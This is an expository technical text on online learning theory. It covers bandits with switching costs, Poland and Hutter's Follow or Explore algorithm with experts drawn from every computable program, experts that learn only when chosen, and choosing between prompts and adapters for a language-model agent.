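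For bandit feedback with switching costs, Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate up to a constant factor. It is the smaller of $T$ and

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\ln^{2/3}(2+T/K)}.$$

Simple blocks are therefore not optimal, because they do not achieve the logarithm in the denominator. Gan improves on them by getting more information from each switch. The learner draws two candidate options for a block and switches between them at a random time. It then compares the average loss just before the switch with the average just after it, over windows of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds, and gives each window equal weight. Rounds closer to the switch are in more windows, so their losses count more. These losses are also more useful, because the part of the loss common to both options has had less time to drift.

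Gan's learner also makes short detours to a newly drawn option, and a large loss makes a detour more likely. Repeating one option makes the loss estimates noisier if its losses are similar from round to round. In that case a large loss predicts more large losses, so leaving after one avoids enough loss on average to offset the extra noise.

The improvement matters more for theory than for practice. Gan's upper bound is 310 times the rate above. In the running example the bound exceeds 10,000, so it guarantees nothing there. With ten options, it is smaller than the bound for blocks with Exp3 only in games longer than about $10^{426}$ rounds.

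## Can the learner compete with every computable strategy?

In the long run, the learner can compete with every computable strategy, provided we judge each strategy on the history that the learner's own choices produced. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) proves this for an algorithm called Follow or Explore, which works with bandit feedback in reactive environments. The algorithm allows infinitely many experts, so every computer program can be one. However, the guarantee takes effect so late that it is useful in practice only for the shortest programs.

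### Follow or Explore

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values*, gave a simpler version for $N$ experts a few months earlier. The learner keeps a total $\hat L(i)$ of estimated losses for each expert $i$, starting at 0. Phase $j$ runs as follows.

1. With probability $\gamma_j = j^{-1/4}$, explore by picking one of the $N$ experts uniformly at random.
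2. Otherwise, exploit. Draw a new random number $q(i)$ for each expert from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and pick the expert with the smallest $\eta_j\hat L(i) - q(i)$, where $\eta_j = j^{-3/4}$.
3. Follow the chosen expert for $B_j = \lfloor j^{1/8}\rfloor$ rounds and add up the losses.
4. After an exploration phase, multiply this sum by $N/\gamma_j$ and add the result to the chosen expert's total. After an exploitation phase, leave all totals as they are.

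Step 2 is a form of Hannan's method, which follows the leader after a random disturbance. In step 4, the learner divides the loss by $\gamma_j/N$, the probability of exploring that expert, which makes the estimate unbiased, as in Exp3. For example, with ten experts, phase 10,000 lasts three rounds, and the learner explores in it with probability 0.1. If it explores an expert and loses 2 over the phase, that expert's total rises by $2\times 10/0.1 = 200$. Since $\eta_j = 0.001$, the expert's score rises by 0.2, which is small compared with the random numbers.

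The learner discards what it sees while exploiting because this is the simplest way to keep its estimates unbiased. The Strategic Experts Algorithm learns from every phase, but de Farias and Megiddo's 2003 paper gave no rate of convergence for it, and Poland and Hutter wanted an algorithm that had one.

### Why the losses have to grow

The bounds for Hedge and Exp3 assume that no loss exceeds 1. If the learner treats a phase as a single decision, that decision's loss can be as large as the number of rounds in the phase. The phases have to grow, as in EEE, because any fixed length might be too short. The proof therefore has to allow for losses up to $B_j$ in phase $j$.

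Phases lengthen slowly, to two rounds at phase 256, three at phase 6,561 and four at phase 65,536, which begins after about 190,000 rounds. Against Tit-for-Tat, a learner that has been defecting needs phases of at least two rounds to see cooperation earn more than defection, so it gets its first evidence for cooperating in phase 256.

If phase $j$ has length $j^\beta$, the largest terms in the proof add up to order $J^{3/4+\beta}$ over $J$ phases. Poland and Hutter require $\beta<1/4$ to keep this sum sublinear in $J$.

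### The chain of inequalities

The proof goes from the learner's loss to the loss of any expert $i$ through five intermediate quantities, and each step adds a limited amount. The last column of the table omits logarithms and the number of experts.

| From | To | Added loss, at most | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| learner's actual loss | its expected loss | $\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)\sum_j B_j^2}$ | $J^{5/8}$ |
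| learner's expected loss | loss of the perturbed leader, which never explores | $\sum_j \gamma_j B_j$ | $J^{7/8}$ |
| perturbed leader's true loss | its estimated loss | 0 | 0 |
| perturbed leader's estimated loss | estimated loss of a leader that can look ahead | $\sum_j \eta_j B_j^2N^2/\gamma_j$ | $J^{3/4}$ |
| estimated loss of the leader that looks ahead | estimated loss of expert $i$ | $\ln N/\eta_J$ | $J^{3/4}$ |
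| expert $i$'s estimated loss | its true loss | $\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)\sum_j B_j^2N^2/\gamma_j^2}$ | $J^{7/8}$ |

The top and bottom rows both use Azuma's inequality, which limits how large a sum of random errors can get if each error is bounded and has mean zero given the past. Each bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. The errors in the bottom row are much larger because a single estimate can be as high as $B_jN/\gamma_j$.

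Exploring adds at most $B_j$ to the loss in a phase and happens with probability $\gamma_j$, which gives the second row. The third row adds nothing because the estimates are unbiased and the perturbed leader's choice does not depend on the exploration draw in the same phase.

The leader that looks ahead exists only in the proof. It uses the same rule as the perturbed leader, but its scores include the estimated losses of the current phase. Including them shifts the gaps between the experts' scores by at most $x = \eta_jB_jN/\gamma_j$. When an exponentially distributed number exceeds a threshold, it exceeds it by more than $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. The two leaders therefore pick any given expert with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most $e^{x}$, and their estimated losses differ by at most $x$ times the largest possible estimate. All the estimates are 0 outside exploration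 phases, so this difference is multiplied by $\gamma_j$.

Without the random numbers, a leader that looked ahead would never lose more than the best expert. With them, its loss can exceed expert $i$'s by at most the difference between the largest of the $N$ random numbers and expert $i$'s own, divided by $\eta_J$. The largest averages at most $1+\ln N$ and expert $i$'s own averages 1, so the average excess is at most $\ln N/\eta_J$.

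Adding up the rows gives an excess loss of order $N^2J^{7/8}\sqrt{\ln J}$ over $J$ phases, with probability at least $1-J^{-2}$ if $\delta=J^{-2}$.

### From phases to rounds

Phase $j$ has length $j^{1/8}$, so $J$ phases take a total of $T$ rounds, where $T$ is of order $J^{9/8}$. This makes $J$ of order $T^{8/9}$ and the excess loss of order $T^{7/9}$, ignoring the logarithm.

Poland and Hutter state a looser bound. The exponent in their proof is 8/9, which comes from multiplying the average shortfall per phase, $J^{-1/8} = T^{-1/9}$, by the number of rounds. They round it up to 9/10, which also absorbs the logarithm. The learner's total loss is at most that of any expert plus a term of order $T^{9/10}$. The average shortfall per round is therefore of order $T^{-1/10}$, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many rounds.

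Poland's *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits* avoids the bottom row. In each phase, the perturbed leader has the same expected loss as a virtual algorithm that draws its random numbers once and keeps them for the whole game. The virtual algorithm makes no decisions, so the environment cannot react to it. The proof can therefore run the virtual algorithm on the finished game, treat the losses as fixed in advance, and compare expected losses throughout.

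For one-round phases, this gives an expected regret of at most $4(TN\sqrt{\ln N})^{2/3}$ if $T$ is at least $(N\ln N)^2$. With ten experts and a million rounds, the bound is about 245,000, or 0.245 per round. Poland also analyses a variant that uses all the observations and has regret of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, like Exp3. This variant needs the probability of choosing each expert, which the learner can only approximate by drawing on the order of $t^2\ln t$ samples in round $t$. For growing phases, the same argument improves the average shortfall to $T^{-1/3+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. A learner that uses only the observations from its exploration phases cannot do better than $T^{-1/3}$, because its regret is at least of order $T^{2/3}$.

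### Infinitely many experts

A learner cannot pick uniformly from an infinite list, so each expert gets a prior weight $w_i>0$, and the weights add up to at most 1. In Follow or Explore, the learner explores by drawing experts in proportion to their weights. When exploiting, it adds a penalty of $\ln(1/w_i)$ to expert $i$'s score, so an expert with a small weight needs a better record before the learner follows it.

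The learner divides by the probability of exploring an expert, so arbitrarily small weights would leave its estimates with no upper bound, and two rows of the table depend on such a bound. Poland and Hutter therefore admit expert $i$ only from phase $w_i^{-16}$, so every active expert in phase $j$ has a weight of at least $j^{-1/16}$. Only finitely many experts are active at a time, which also makes the algorithm computable if the experts are.

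An expert with weight 1/2 enters in phase 65,536 and one with weight 1/4 in phase $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. The learner can play anything until the first expert enters. Before an expert enters, its total grows by the largest possible estimate in every phase. This growth adds a term of order $w_i^{-22}$ to the bound. The number of phases before entry contributes 16 to the exponent, and the size of the estimates at that time contributes 6.

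The phases are also shorter, with $B_j=\lfloor j^{1/16}\rfloor$. The resulting bound on the excess loss against expert $i$ is of order

$$w_i^{-22} + \ln(1/w_i)\,T^{9/10}.$$

Converting $J^{7/8}$ directly gives the exponent 14/17 instead of 9/10, and Poland and Hutter's own proof has 15/17.

### What the learner is compared with

The benchmark is the sum, over all phases, of the loss that expert $i$ would have had if the learner had given it control for that phase, starting from the history the learner had actually produced. The environment's reactions during a phase therefore depend on expert $i$'s choices in that phase and the learner's actual choices before it. If every phase lasted one round, this would be the benchmark used in external regret, and if a single phase lasted the whole game, it would be the benchmark used in policy regret.

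The benchmark is close to following the expert from the start if the expert can quickly undo the effects of earlier choices. If, after at most $m$ rounds of following expert $i$, the losses are the same as if the learner had followed it all along, the two benchmarks differ by at most $m$ per phase, or $mJ$ in total. For finitely many experts this is of order $mT^{8/9}$, so policy regret is sublinear. With the shorter phases for infinitely many experts it is of order $mT^{16/17}$, which is more than the $T^{9/10}$ in the bound, so the average shortfall against following the expert from the start is only guaranteed to fall like $T^{-1/17}$.

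Tit-for-Tat is an environment of this kind with $m=1$. If the learner defects just before a phase, the cooperating expert takes 30 rounds to bring its average within 0.1 of its long-run value. With $B_j=\lfloor j^{1/8}\rfloor$, the first phase that long is phase $30^8$, or about 656 billion.

Poland and Hutter prove a general result for Markov decision processes, environments whose next state depends only on the current state and action. If some computable strategy can reach an ideal sequence of states within a fixed number of rounds, Follow or Explore performs optimally in the long run.

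In other environments, the benchmark can be far worse than what the expert would have achieved if followed from the start. In Poland and Hutter's "heaven-hell" example, one expert always prays and the other always curses. Praying has zero loss until the first curse, after which every action has the maximum loss forever. The learner never stops exploring, so it is certain to curse eventually. After that, the praying expert does as badly as the learner on the actual history, so the learner has almost no regret, although it would have had zero loss if it had always prayed.

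They also describe a version in which a learner in hell at round $t$ returns to heaven if it prays for $t$ consecutive rounds. At round 1,000, this takes 1,000 rounds of prayer, or 500 phases of two rounds. The learner explores in about 92 of these phases, and half of its explorations are curses, so the probability that it never curses is below one in $10^{20}$. Escape gets harder the longer the learner is in hell, and with probability 1 it eventually stays there forever. This environment is recoverable in Ryabko and Hutter's sense, but recovery takes too long for it to be value-stable.

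### One expert for every program

To compete with every computable strategy, the learner treats each program of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, as an expert. Before consulting an expert, the learner writes the history of the game on the program's input tape. It then reads the recommendation from the output. With two actions, the first bit is enough. A program that never stops counts as one that outputs only zeros.

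A program of $n$ bits gets weight $2^{-n}$. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. Ray Solomonoff had used the same weights to predict sequences.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a program will stop, so this learner is not computable. Poland and Hutter make it computable by cutting off each program after a number of steps that grows with time, such as $2^j$ in phase $j$. The learner then competes with every strategy that stays within the time limit.

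For every computable strategy, the learner's average loss is in the long run at most the strategy's, measured on the learner's history. This requires no assumption about the environment. AIXI, Hutter's earlier model of a universal agent, has a prior over possible environments instead of strategies, and plans its actions with the resulting forecasts.

### Why the guarantee is empty in practice

Poland and Hutter consider a moderately complex task with a good strategy that fits into 500 bits, about the length of a sentence. The strategy's weight is $2^{-500}$, or about $3\times10^{-151}$, which they call indistinguishable from zero in practice. The strategy enters in phase $2^{8000}$, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The term $w_i^{-22}$ is $2^{11000}$, so the bound guarantees nothing for games of fewer than about $10^{3311}$ rounds. Even a ten-bit program enters only in phase $2^{160}$,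 or about $10^{48}$.

Most of this comes from bandit feedback. With full information, Hedge can start expert $i$ with the weight $w_i$, which replaces $\ln N$ with $\ln(1/w_i)$ in its regret bound. For the 500-bit strategy, $\ln(1/w_i)$ is only 347, so the external regret is at most 1,316 over 10,000 rounds. With bandit feedback, the worst-case regret is of order at least $\sqrt{TN}$, which is less than $T$ only if there are more rounds than experts. Poland and Hutter call this a general shortcoming of bandit algorithms for experts and think their bounds can matter only for small classes with equal weights.

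Exp4 avoids much of this regret by crediting every expert that recommended the action taken. This is harder in a reactive environment, because an expert that agrees with the learner now may have recommended different actions earlier, which would have led to a different history. Poland and Hutter discard the feedback about other experts instead of tracking which ones it applies to.

Meng's later paper, *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts*, gives a regret bound with a smaller extra term. The bound is of order $i^*K+\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $i^*$ is the best expert's unknown position in the list and $K$ is the number of actions. But if the list contains all binary strings in order of length, a 500-bit program comes after about $2^{500}$ others, so this bound is also useless for it.

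The algorithm may do better than its bound, but Poland and Hutter doubt that it would usually learn fast enough. Even after it has identified which of two experts is good, it still explores in 10% of phases around phase 10,000 and in 1% around phase 100 million. They call the algorithm "too defensive" and consider its defensiveness acceptable only if the class contains mostly good experts.

### Experiments on repeated games

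Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, tested a small version of Follow or Explore against a Bayesian learner based on AIXI. The games had two players with two actions each and rewards from 0 to 4. Games with Follow or Explore lasted 20,000 rounds. When a player randomized, Poland and Hutter usually averaged ten runs.

Follow or Explore had 16 experts with equal weights. Each expert was a table that gave an action for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the main version, the learner also learned from exploitation phases, dividing each loss by a simulated estimate of the probability of choosing that expert. Phase $j$ had length $j^{0.24}$, much longer than in the theorem. Phases reached two rounds at phase 18 and seven rounds before the end of the game. By the end, the learner had explored about 640 times, or 40 times per expert.

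The Bayesian learner assumes that the opponent's next move depends only on the two players' previous moves, with unknown probabilities. It estimates these from past frequencies, adding 1 to each count. For example, if the opponent has defected all three times in some situation, the learner estimates a 1/5 probability of cooperation there. It then looks up to eight rounds ahead and chooses the action with the best expected total, accounting for how its estimates would change.

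In three of the games, a player can cooperate or defect. Their rewards for the learner are as follows.

| Game | Both defect | Only learner defects | Only learner cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Chicken | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In the Battle of the Sexes, the players earn something only if they choose the same action, but they disagree about which action is better. Matching Pennies is the constant-sum game described earlier.

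Some opponents played strict forms of Tit-for-Tat, cooperating only after the learner had cooperated two or three times in a row. In Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes, a "stubborn" opponent gave way only after the learner had insisted three times in a row.

| Game and opponent | Follow or Explore | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, three cooperations needed | learns to cooperate | keeps defecting |
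| Stag Hunt, two cooperations needed | learns to cooperate | cooperates only if it looks nine rounds ahead |
| Stag Hunt, three cooperations needed | learns to cooperate | keeps defecting |
| Chicken, stubborn opponent | gets the opponent to give way | gives way |
| Battle of the Sexes, stubborn opponent | gets its preferred action | gives way |
| Matching Pennies, opponent that alternates | exploits the pattern | exploits the pattern |

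Where the Bayesian learner succeeded, it learned much faster than Follow or Explore. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it settled after a few exploratory moves on cooperating with Tit-for-Tat and with the variant that needs two cooperations before it cooperates. It failed where a reward came only after several unrewarded moves. Against the variant that needs three cooperations, cooperating for eight rounds earns 15 and defecting earns 8, so cooperating is better within the learner's horizon. But the learner assigns a low probability to the opponent cooperating after three cooperations, and it would need a much longer horizon for the possible gain to outweigh that. Follow or Explore tries its experts at random, so it finds such rewards without first assigning them a high probability.

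The original form of Follow or Explore, which learns only from exploration phases, took 100,000 rounds in Stag Hunt to reach the level that the faster form reached in 20,000. Because the experiments used so few experts, they are evidence about how the method explores, but not about how a learner would perform with every program as an expert. Every opponent that required patience could be won over at any time, so none of these opponents tested how the learner handles mistakes it cannot undo.

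When two learners played each other, they rarely cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Follow or Explore usually ended up in mutual defection, whether it played a copy of itself or the Bayesian learner. In Stag Hunt, Follow or Explore and the Bayesian learner learned to cooperate in almost half of the runs. In Chicken, the Bayesian learner usually learned to defect while Follow or Explore was still playing almost at random, so Follow or Explore's best response was to give way. Fast learning was thus an advantage against another learner but a disadvantage against a stubborn opponent, so Poland and Hutter questioned whether any balance of exploration and exploitation is best in every environment.

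## What if the experts have memories of their own?

If the experts have memories of their own, a learner can have linear policy regret even in an oblivious environment, where the losses are fixed before round 1. In such an environment, external regret and policy regret are equal only if the learner's choices don't affect the experts' advice. The choices do affect the advice if, for example, an expert improves with practice and gets practice only when the learner follows it. How much regret is unavoidable depends mainly on whether the learner can find out, or restore, the state an expert would be in if the learner had followed it from the start.

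### Heuristics that keep running

The easiest case is an expert whose state develops the same way whether or not the learner follows it. Coşa and Eliáš study this case for metrical task systems, a general model of problems in which changing position has a cost. An algorithm is always in one of several states, with a distance between any two of them. At each step it receives the current cost of every state, then stays or moves. Its cost for the step is the distance it moves plus the cost of the state it ends up in. In caching, for instance, the state is the set of pages in a small fast memory, and moving means loading pages that a program has requested.

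The learner has $N$ heuristics for such a problem and can ask only one of them per step for its current state, perhaps because each runs a prediction model that takes a lot of computation. That state alone does not reveal the heuristic's cost. In caching, a state that contains the requested page has zero cost and every other state has infinite cost, so a sensible heuristic's entire cost comes from moving between states. To calculate the cost of a step, the learner needs the heuristic's state in that step and the one before. If a heuristic needs time to warm up, the learner has to query it for more steps in a row. Let $q\ge2$ be the number of consecutive queries needed to learn one cost.

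Playing in fixed blocks, which works against environments with a bounded memory, fails here. The environment can make the heuristics move only at the boundaries between blocks, where the learner switches heuristics, so the learner never observes a cost. Blocks can also add too much cost when the best heuristic's total cost is small. Suppose that total is 1,000 over a million steps. To switch far fewer than 1,000 times, the learner needs blocks much longer than 1,000 steps, and a single block spent on a bad heuristic can then cost more than the best heuristic does in the whole game.

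Coşa and Eliáš therefore separate testing a heuristic from following it.

1. The learner keeps Hedge's probabilities over the heuristics and follows one drawn from them. It changes to another only as often as the changes in the probabilities require.
2. After each ordinary step, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, it starts a test. It picks a heuristic uniformly at random and queries it until it learns one cost.
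3. During the test it does not copy the tested heuristic. It starts from the last known state of the heuristic it was following, and moves to whichever state has the smallest sum of distance and current cost.
4. It passes the observed cost to Hedge, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a 0 for every other heuristic.

The tests start at random times, so the environment cannot hide costs at moments when it knows the learner will not be looking.

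Let OPT be the total cost of the best heuristic. Leaving out everything except OPT, the tests add about $\varepsilon\,\text{OPT}$ to the learner's cost, and Hedge's reactions to noise add $\gamma\,\text{OPT}$, where $\gamma$ is roughly its learning rate. Finding the best heuristic adds about $1/(\varepsilon\gamma)$, because Hedge receives information in only a share $\varepsilon$ of the steps. With $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ both of order $\text{OPT}^{-1/3}$, each of the three terms is of order $\text{OPT}^{2/3}$. The full regret bound is of order

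$$(DN\ln N)^{1/3}\,q^{2/3}\,\text{OPT}^{2/3},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two states. The number of steps does not appear, so long quiet periods do not weaken the guarantee. If OPT grows eightfold, the bound on the regret halves as a share of OPT. A learner can therefore put a cautious algorithm with a proven worst-case guarantee on the list beside several speculative ones, and in the long run pay hardly more than whichever does best.

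No learner can improve on $\text{OPT}^{2/3}$ regret by more than a logarithmic factor, even with $q=2$. The proof turns the problem of bandits with switching costs into a metrical task system. Each heuristic stays in its own region of the space, and each round of the bandit problem becomes three steps. In the second step, the system must choose between two positions. In the third, one of them has zero cost and the other has a prohibitive cost. A heuristic chooses the wrong position with probability equal to half its bandit loss, and correcting the mistake costs 2, so its expected extra cost equals the loss. Changing regions costs 1 more than staying. Although the learner sees every cost before it moves, it can't tell which position is right until the third step.

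### Policies whose state the learner loses

The learner is much worse off if nobody updates the expert's memory while the learner does something else. *Chasing Ghosts* (Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz, 2014) studies reference policies with a finite number of states. The current state determines the policy's action, and the reward of that action determines the next state. The rewards don't depend on the learner's earlier actions, and the learner sees only the rewards of the actions it takes.

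In one example, a driver chooses among three routes every day. A policy recommends tomorrow's route based on today's reward, a number between 0 and 1. It recommends route 1 if the reward is within 1/6 of 1/2, route 2 if the reward is more than 1/3 away from 1/2, and route 3 otherwise. The policy does not specify the first day's route, so there are three reference policies, one for each start. Suppose the driver has been following one of them and it recommends route 2, but he tries route 3 instead. The next recommendation depends on the reward of route 2, which he never saw. He no longer knows which route the policy would take, and he cannot find out by watching the routes, because nothing marks which policy is on which route.

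With full information, the driver could simulate all three policies and run Hedge on them, with regret of order $\sqrt T$. With bandit feedback, Feige and colleagues prove that for $k$ policies with $S$ states each, an algorithm can guarantee regret of order

$$\sqrt{kS}\;\frac{T\log\log T}{\log^{1/4}T},$$

and that no algorithm can guarantee less than order $T/\log^{3/2}T$, even in the driver's problem. Regret is sublinear, but only barely. If the lower bound were attainable, halving the average regret per round would take a game of about 3.3 billion rounds instead of one million, whereas at the rate of $\sqrt T$ it would take four million. The upper bound is worse still. With three policies of three states, natural logarithms and no constant factor, it drops below $T$ only when $T$ has nearly two million digits.

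The learner is always either following the best policy in the right state or doing something else. Feige and colleagues model these two situations as the arms of a "hidden bandit". The learner can stay in the first situation indefinitely, because it sees the rewards it needs to update the state. If it leaves, it can only guess a policy and a state, and the guess is right with probability $1/(kS)$. It never learns which situation it is in.

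If the best policy earned the same reward $r$ in every round, the learner could still do well by guessing occasionally until it noticed that $r$ kept recurring, then guessing again whenever a reward fell below $r$. The general algorithm relies on a lemma about stretches in which rewards roughly repeat. The exact rate is known to be $T/\log T$ in the special case where the right state earns a fixed amount more than the wrong one in every round and the learner decides whether to guess again using only the rewards since its last guess.

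### Experts that learn only when chosen

An expert may also be a learner. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (Singla, Hassani and Krause, 2017) describes a website that recommends discount coupons from several marketplaces, each of which is learning what its customers want. When the website shows one marketplace's coupon, only that marketplace learns from the customer's response.

This can make a learner abandon a good expert too early. Suppose expert A loses 1 per round until it has had 1,000 rounds of practice, and 0 afterwards, while expert B always loses 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that always followed A would lose 1,000. Exp3 has an external regret of at most 167 here, and it loses 1/2 more in each round with the untrained A than in a round with B. It therefore follows A at most 333 times on average before A is fully trained, and in most runs A never finishes training. In those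 runs Exp3 loses at least 5,000. Its external regret is still small because the untrained A would have done badly in each of those rounds.

Longer phases would eventually train expert A, but Singla and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing experts works in every case. For every rule, there are oblivious losses and experts for which the regret against always following the best expert grows in proportion to $T$, even though each expert would have sublinear regret if the learner always followed it.

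The proof uses two experts. Expert 1 runs Hedge on two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and sees both losses whenever the learner follows it. Expert 2 has only one action. The environment picks one of three loss sequences at random, and the sequences agree for long enough that the learner has to guard against all of them. The table gives the first sequence for a game of 12,000 rounds. The last column shows, up to a vanishing share of the rounds, how the learner must behave to avoid linear regret.

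| Rounds | Loss of $a_1$ | Loss of $a_2$ | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3,000 | 1 | 1/2 | expert 1 |
| 3,001–6,000 | 0 | 1/2 | expert 2 at least 1,000 times |
| 6,001–11,000 | 1/2 | 1/2 | expert 1 |
| 11,001–12,000 | 0 | 1/2 | expert 1 |

In the second period the learner must follow expert 2 for at least 1,000 rounds, because otherwise it would have linear regret on the second sequence. Expert 1 misses those rounds, and in each of them $a_1$ was better than $a_2$ by 1/2. At round 11,000 the two actions have actually lost the same amount, but in expert 1's records $a_1$ has lost 500 more than $a_2$. The last 1,000 rounds are only just enough to close that gap, so expert 1 recommends $a_2$ until the end. The learner loses at least about 5,955 in total. If the learner had always followed expert 1, expert 1 would have switched to $a_1$ soon after round 11,000 and lost about 5,500.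 The difference is 3.8% of the number of rounds, however long the game is.

The result holds even if the learner knows the experts' algorithms and sees every loss, because the expert's own records are incomplete and nothing in them shows that anything is missing.

### Repairing the gaps

Singla and colleagues repair the gaps by letting the learner withhold feedback. The website in their example handles the customers, so it can decide whether a marketplace hears about a response. This takes one bit of communication per round. The learner chooses experts as Exp3 does, with a small amount of uniform exploration, so that each of the $N$ experts has a probability of at least $\eta/N$. If it follows an expert that had probability $p$, it passes on the feedback with probability $\eta/(Np)$. Every expert then learns in any given round with the same probability,

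$$p\cdot\frac{\eta}{Np}=\frac{\eta}{N}.$$

With two experts and $\eta=0.1$, an expert that the learner follows 95% of the time gets feedback in about one in 19 of those rounds, while one that it follows 5% of the time gets feedback every time it is followed. Each expert therefore gets feedback in about 5% of all rounds, spread evenly over the whole game.

The repair slows the experts down. An expert whose regret would be of order $T^\beta$ with feedback from every round has regret of order $(\alpha T)^\beta/\alpha$ if it gets feedback from only a fraction $\alpha$ of them. Singla and colleagues prove this for a broad class of algorithms based on gradient steps. With $\alpha=\eta/N$ and ignoring factors of $N$, the learner's exploration adds $\eta T$ to the regret and the expert's slower learning adds $T^\beta\eta^{\beta-1}$. These terms are equal when $\eta=T^{-(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)}$, so the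 regret is of order $T^{1/(2-\beta)}$. For experts that run Hedge or Exp3, $\beta$ is 1/2 and the rate is $T^{2/3}$. If the experts do not learn at all, $\beta$ is 0 and the rate is $\sqrt T$, as for ordinary bandits.

In *Learning to Interact with Learning Agents* (2018), Singla, Hassani and Krause simulated the method on the first loss sequence from the proof. The method's regret grew like $T^{0.62}$, while that of Exp3 without the repair grew linearly. When each action's losses were independent draws from a fixed distribution, Exp3 did better than the new method. Missing a stretch of rounds does little harm there because all stretches look alike, so withholding feedback only slows the experts' learning.

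The alternative is to change the losses that the experts see. A "master" algorithm chooses among several bandit algorithms and gives them Exp3's estimates, which divide each loss by the probability of the choice. On average, each algorithm's records then cover the whole game. According to Singla and colleagues, Maillard and Munos proved a regret of order $T^{2/3}$ in 2011 for Exp4 as a master over copies of Exp3, and Agarwal and colleagues improved this to $\sqrt T$ in 2017 with a master called CORRAL. The master has to send the expert the probability of choosing it, not just one bit, and the expert must be an algorithm that accepts rescaled losses. These requirements don't suit a human adviser or a marketplace that uses its own methods.

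### Training several experts at once

If every round's outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, the rounds an expert misses resemble those it sees, and the impossibility result does not apply. The learner then only has to avoid giving up on an expert too early. *UCB-Type Algorithm for Budget-Constrained Expert Learning* (Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for a learner that follows one of $K$ experts per round and can train up to $M$ of them, including the one it follows.

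The M-LCB method assumes a known limit $U(n)$ on each expert's regret after $n$ rounds of training. It uses the expert's average loss so far to compute two bounds on how good the expert can become.

- The lower bound is the average loss, minus $U(n)/n$, minus a margin for chance.
- The upper bound is the average loss plus a margin for chance.

In each round the learner trains the $M$ experts with the smallest lower bounds and takes advice from the one among them with the smallest upper bound. The term $U(n)/n$ keeps the learner from dropping experts that start slowly. Expert A from the earlier example has a regret of $n$ after $n\le1{,}000$ rounds of training, so its lower bound stays below $1-1=0$ and the learner keeps training it until it improves. If its regret limit were $\sqrt n$ instead, $U(n)/n$ would be 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

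An expert's latest state can be poor even if its average is good, so the learner does not use the latest advice directly. It uses an average of the expert's past advice, or a random pick from it. If every expert's own regret is of order $n^\alpha$, the total regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{KT}{M}}+\Bigl(\frac KM\Bigr)^{1-\alpha}T^\alpha,$$

up to logarithms, and Latypov and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for $\alpha$ of at least 1/2. The first term is the price of finding the best expert and the second the price of training. With $\alpha=1/2$, training four experts per round instead of one halves both. For $M=1$ the rate is the same as that of an earlier method called dynamic balancing, which also needs to know how fast the experts learn. If the learner is given a limit $U(n)$ that is too small, nothing in the proof prevents it from dropping the best expert.

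### Choosing prompts and model weights

A language-model system can store what it learns as text, such as prompts and examples, or in its parameters, for instance by loading a different adapter (a small add-on to the model's weights). In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) treat each pair of a text and a set of parameters as an expert. The pairs exist before the game starts, and the learner only chooses among them. Their example is a coding agent that works through a series of tasks in one workspace. If the agent changes its prompt after task 20, it continues from the code it wrote under the old prompt. The lasting state is therefore in the workspace, which all the experts share.

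Kim and colleagues show that the learner's excess loss over the best pair, used from the beginning, splits exactly into three parts. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks the best pair would fail 100 times, and the best prompt with the original parameters would fail 150 times. A learner that can change only the prompt fails 185 times. If we judge each choice on the history the chosen prompt would have produced by itself, the total is 170 failures. The learner's 85 extra failures then split into 50, 20 and 15, the differences between these successive totals.

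- Selection costs $170-150=20$ failures, because the learner had to find the best prompt.
- Restriction costs $150-100=50$, because it could not change the parameters.
- The state effect costs $185-170=15$, because its actual workspace was a mixture left behind by several prompts.

The state effect can also be negative, if one prompt leaves behind work that helps the next.

If a bad choice can permanently damage the workspace, no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret, as in the example of the wrong first move. If the environment instead has a memory of $m$ rounds, and the learner sees the loss each configuration would have had on its own history, the lazy version of Hedge has the same bound as under counterfactual feedback, $2\sqrt{(m+1/8)\,T\ln N}$ for $N$ configurations.

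The value of $m$ can differ between text and parameters, and if a learner changes only one of them, only that one's $m$ enters its regret bound. For example, if there are 10,000 rounds, six prompts, four adapters and 24 pairs, and a prompt affects the next four rounds and an adapter only its own, the bound is 83 for choosing adapters, 544 for choosing prompts and 724 for choosing pairs. But the first two bounds leave out what the learner loses by not choosing among all the pairs. If the best pair is better than the best prompt by 0.02 per round, this loss adds 200 to the 544, for a total of 744, so choosing among pairs has the better guarantee.

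To get the required feedback, the system would have to rerun all 24 pairs on their own histories in every round. Testing one pair per round, in a copy that does not touch the real workspace, reduces the reruns from 240,000 to 10,000 and raises the bound for pairs from 724 to 1,426. Regret still grows like $\sqrt T$ because the tests don't affect later rounds. With bandit feedback alone, using blocks again gives a bound that grows like $T^{2/3}$.

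Kim and colleagues compared ordinary Hedge with its lazy version, which seldom switches experts. The two have the same expected selection cost and differ only in the state effect. In simulations with 4,096 rounds, the lazy version lost less than ordinary Hedge when a mixed history added 0.2 to the loss, and more when a mixed history subtracted 0.2.

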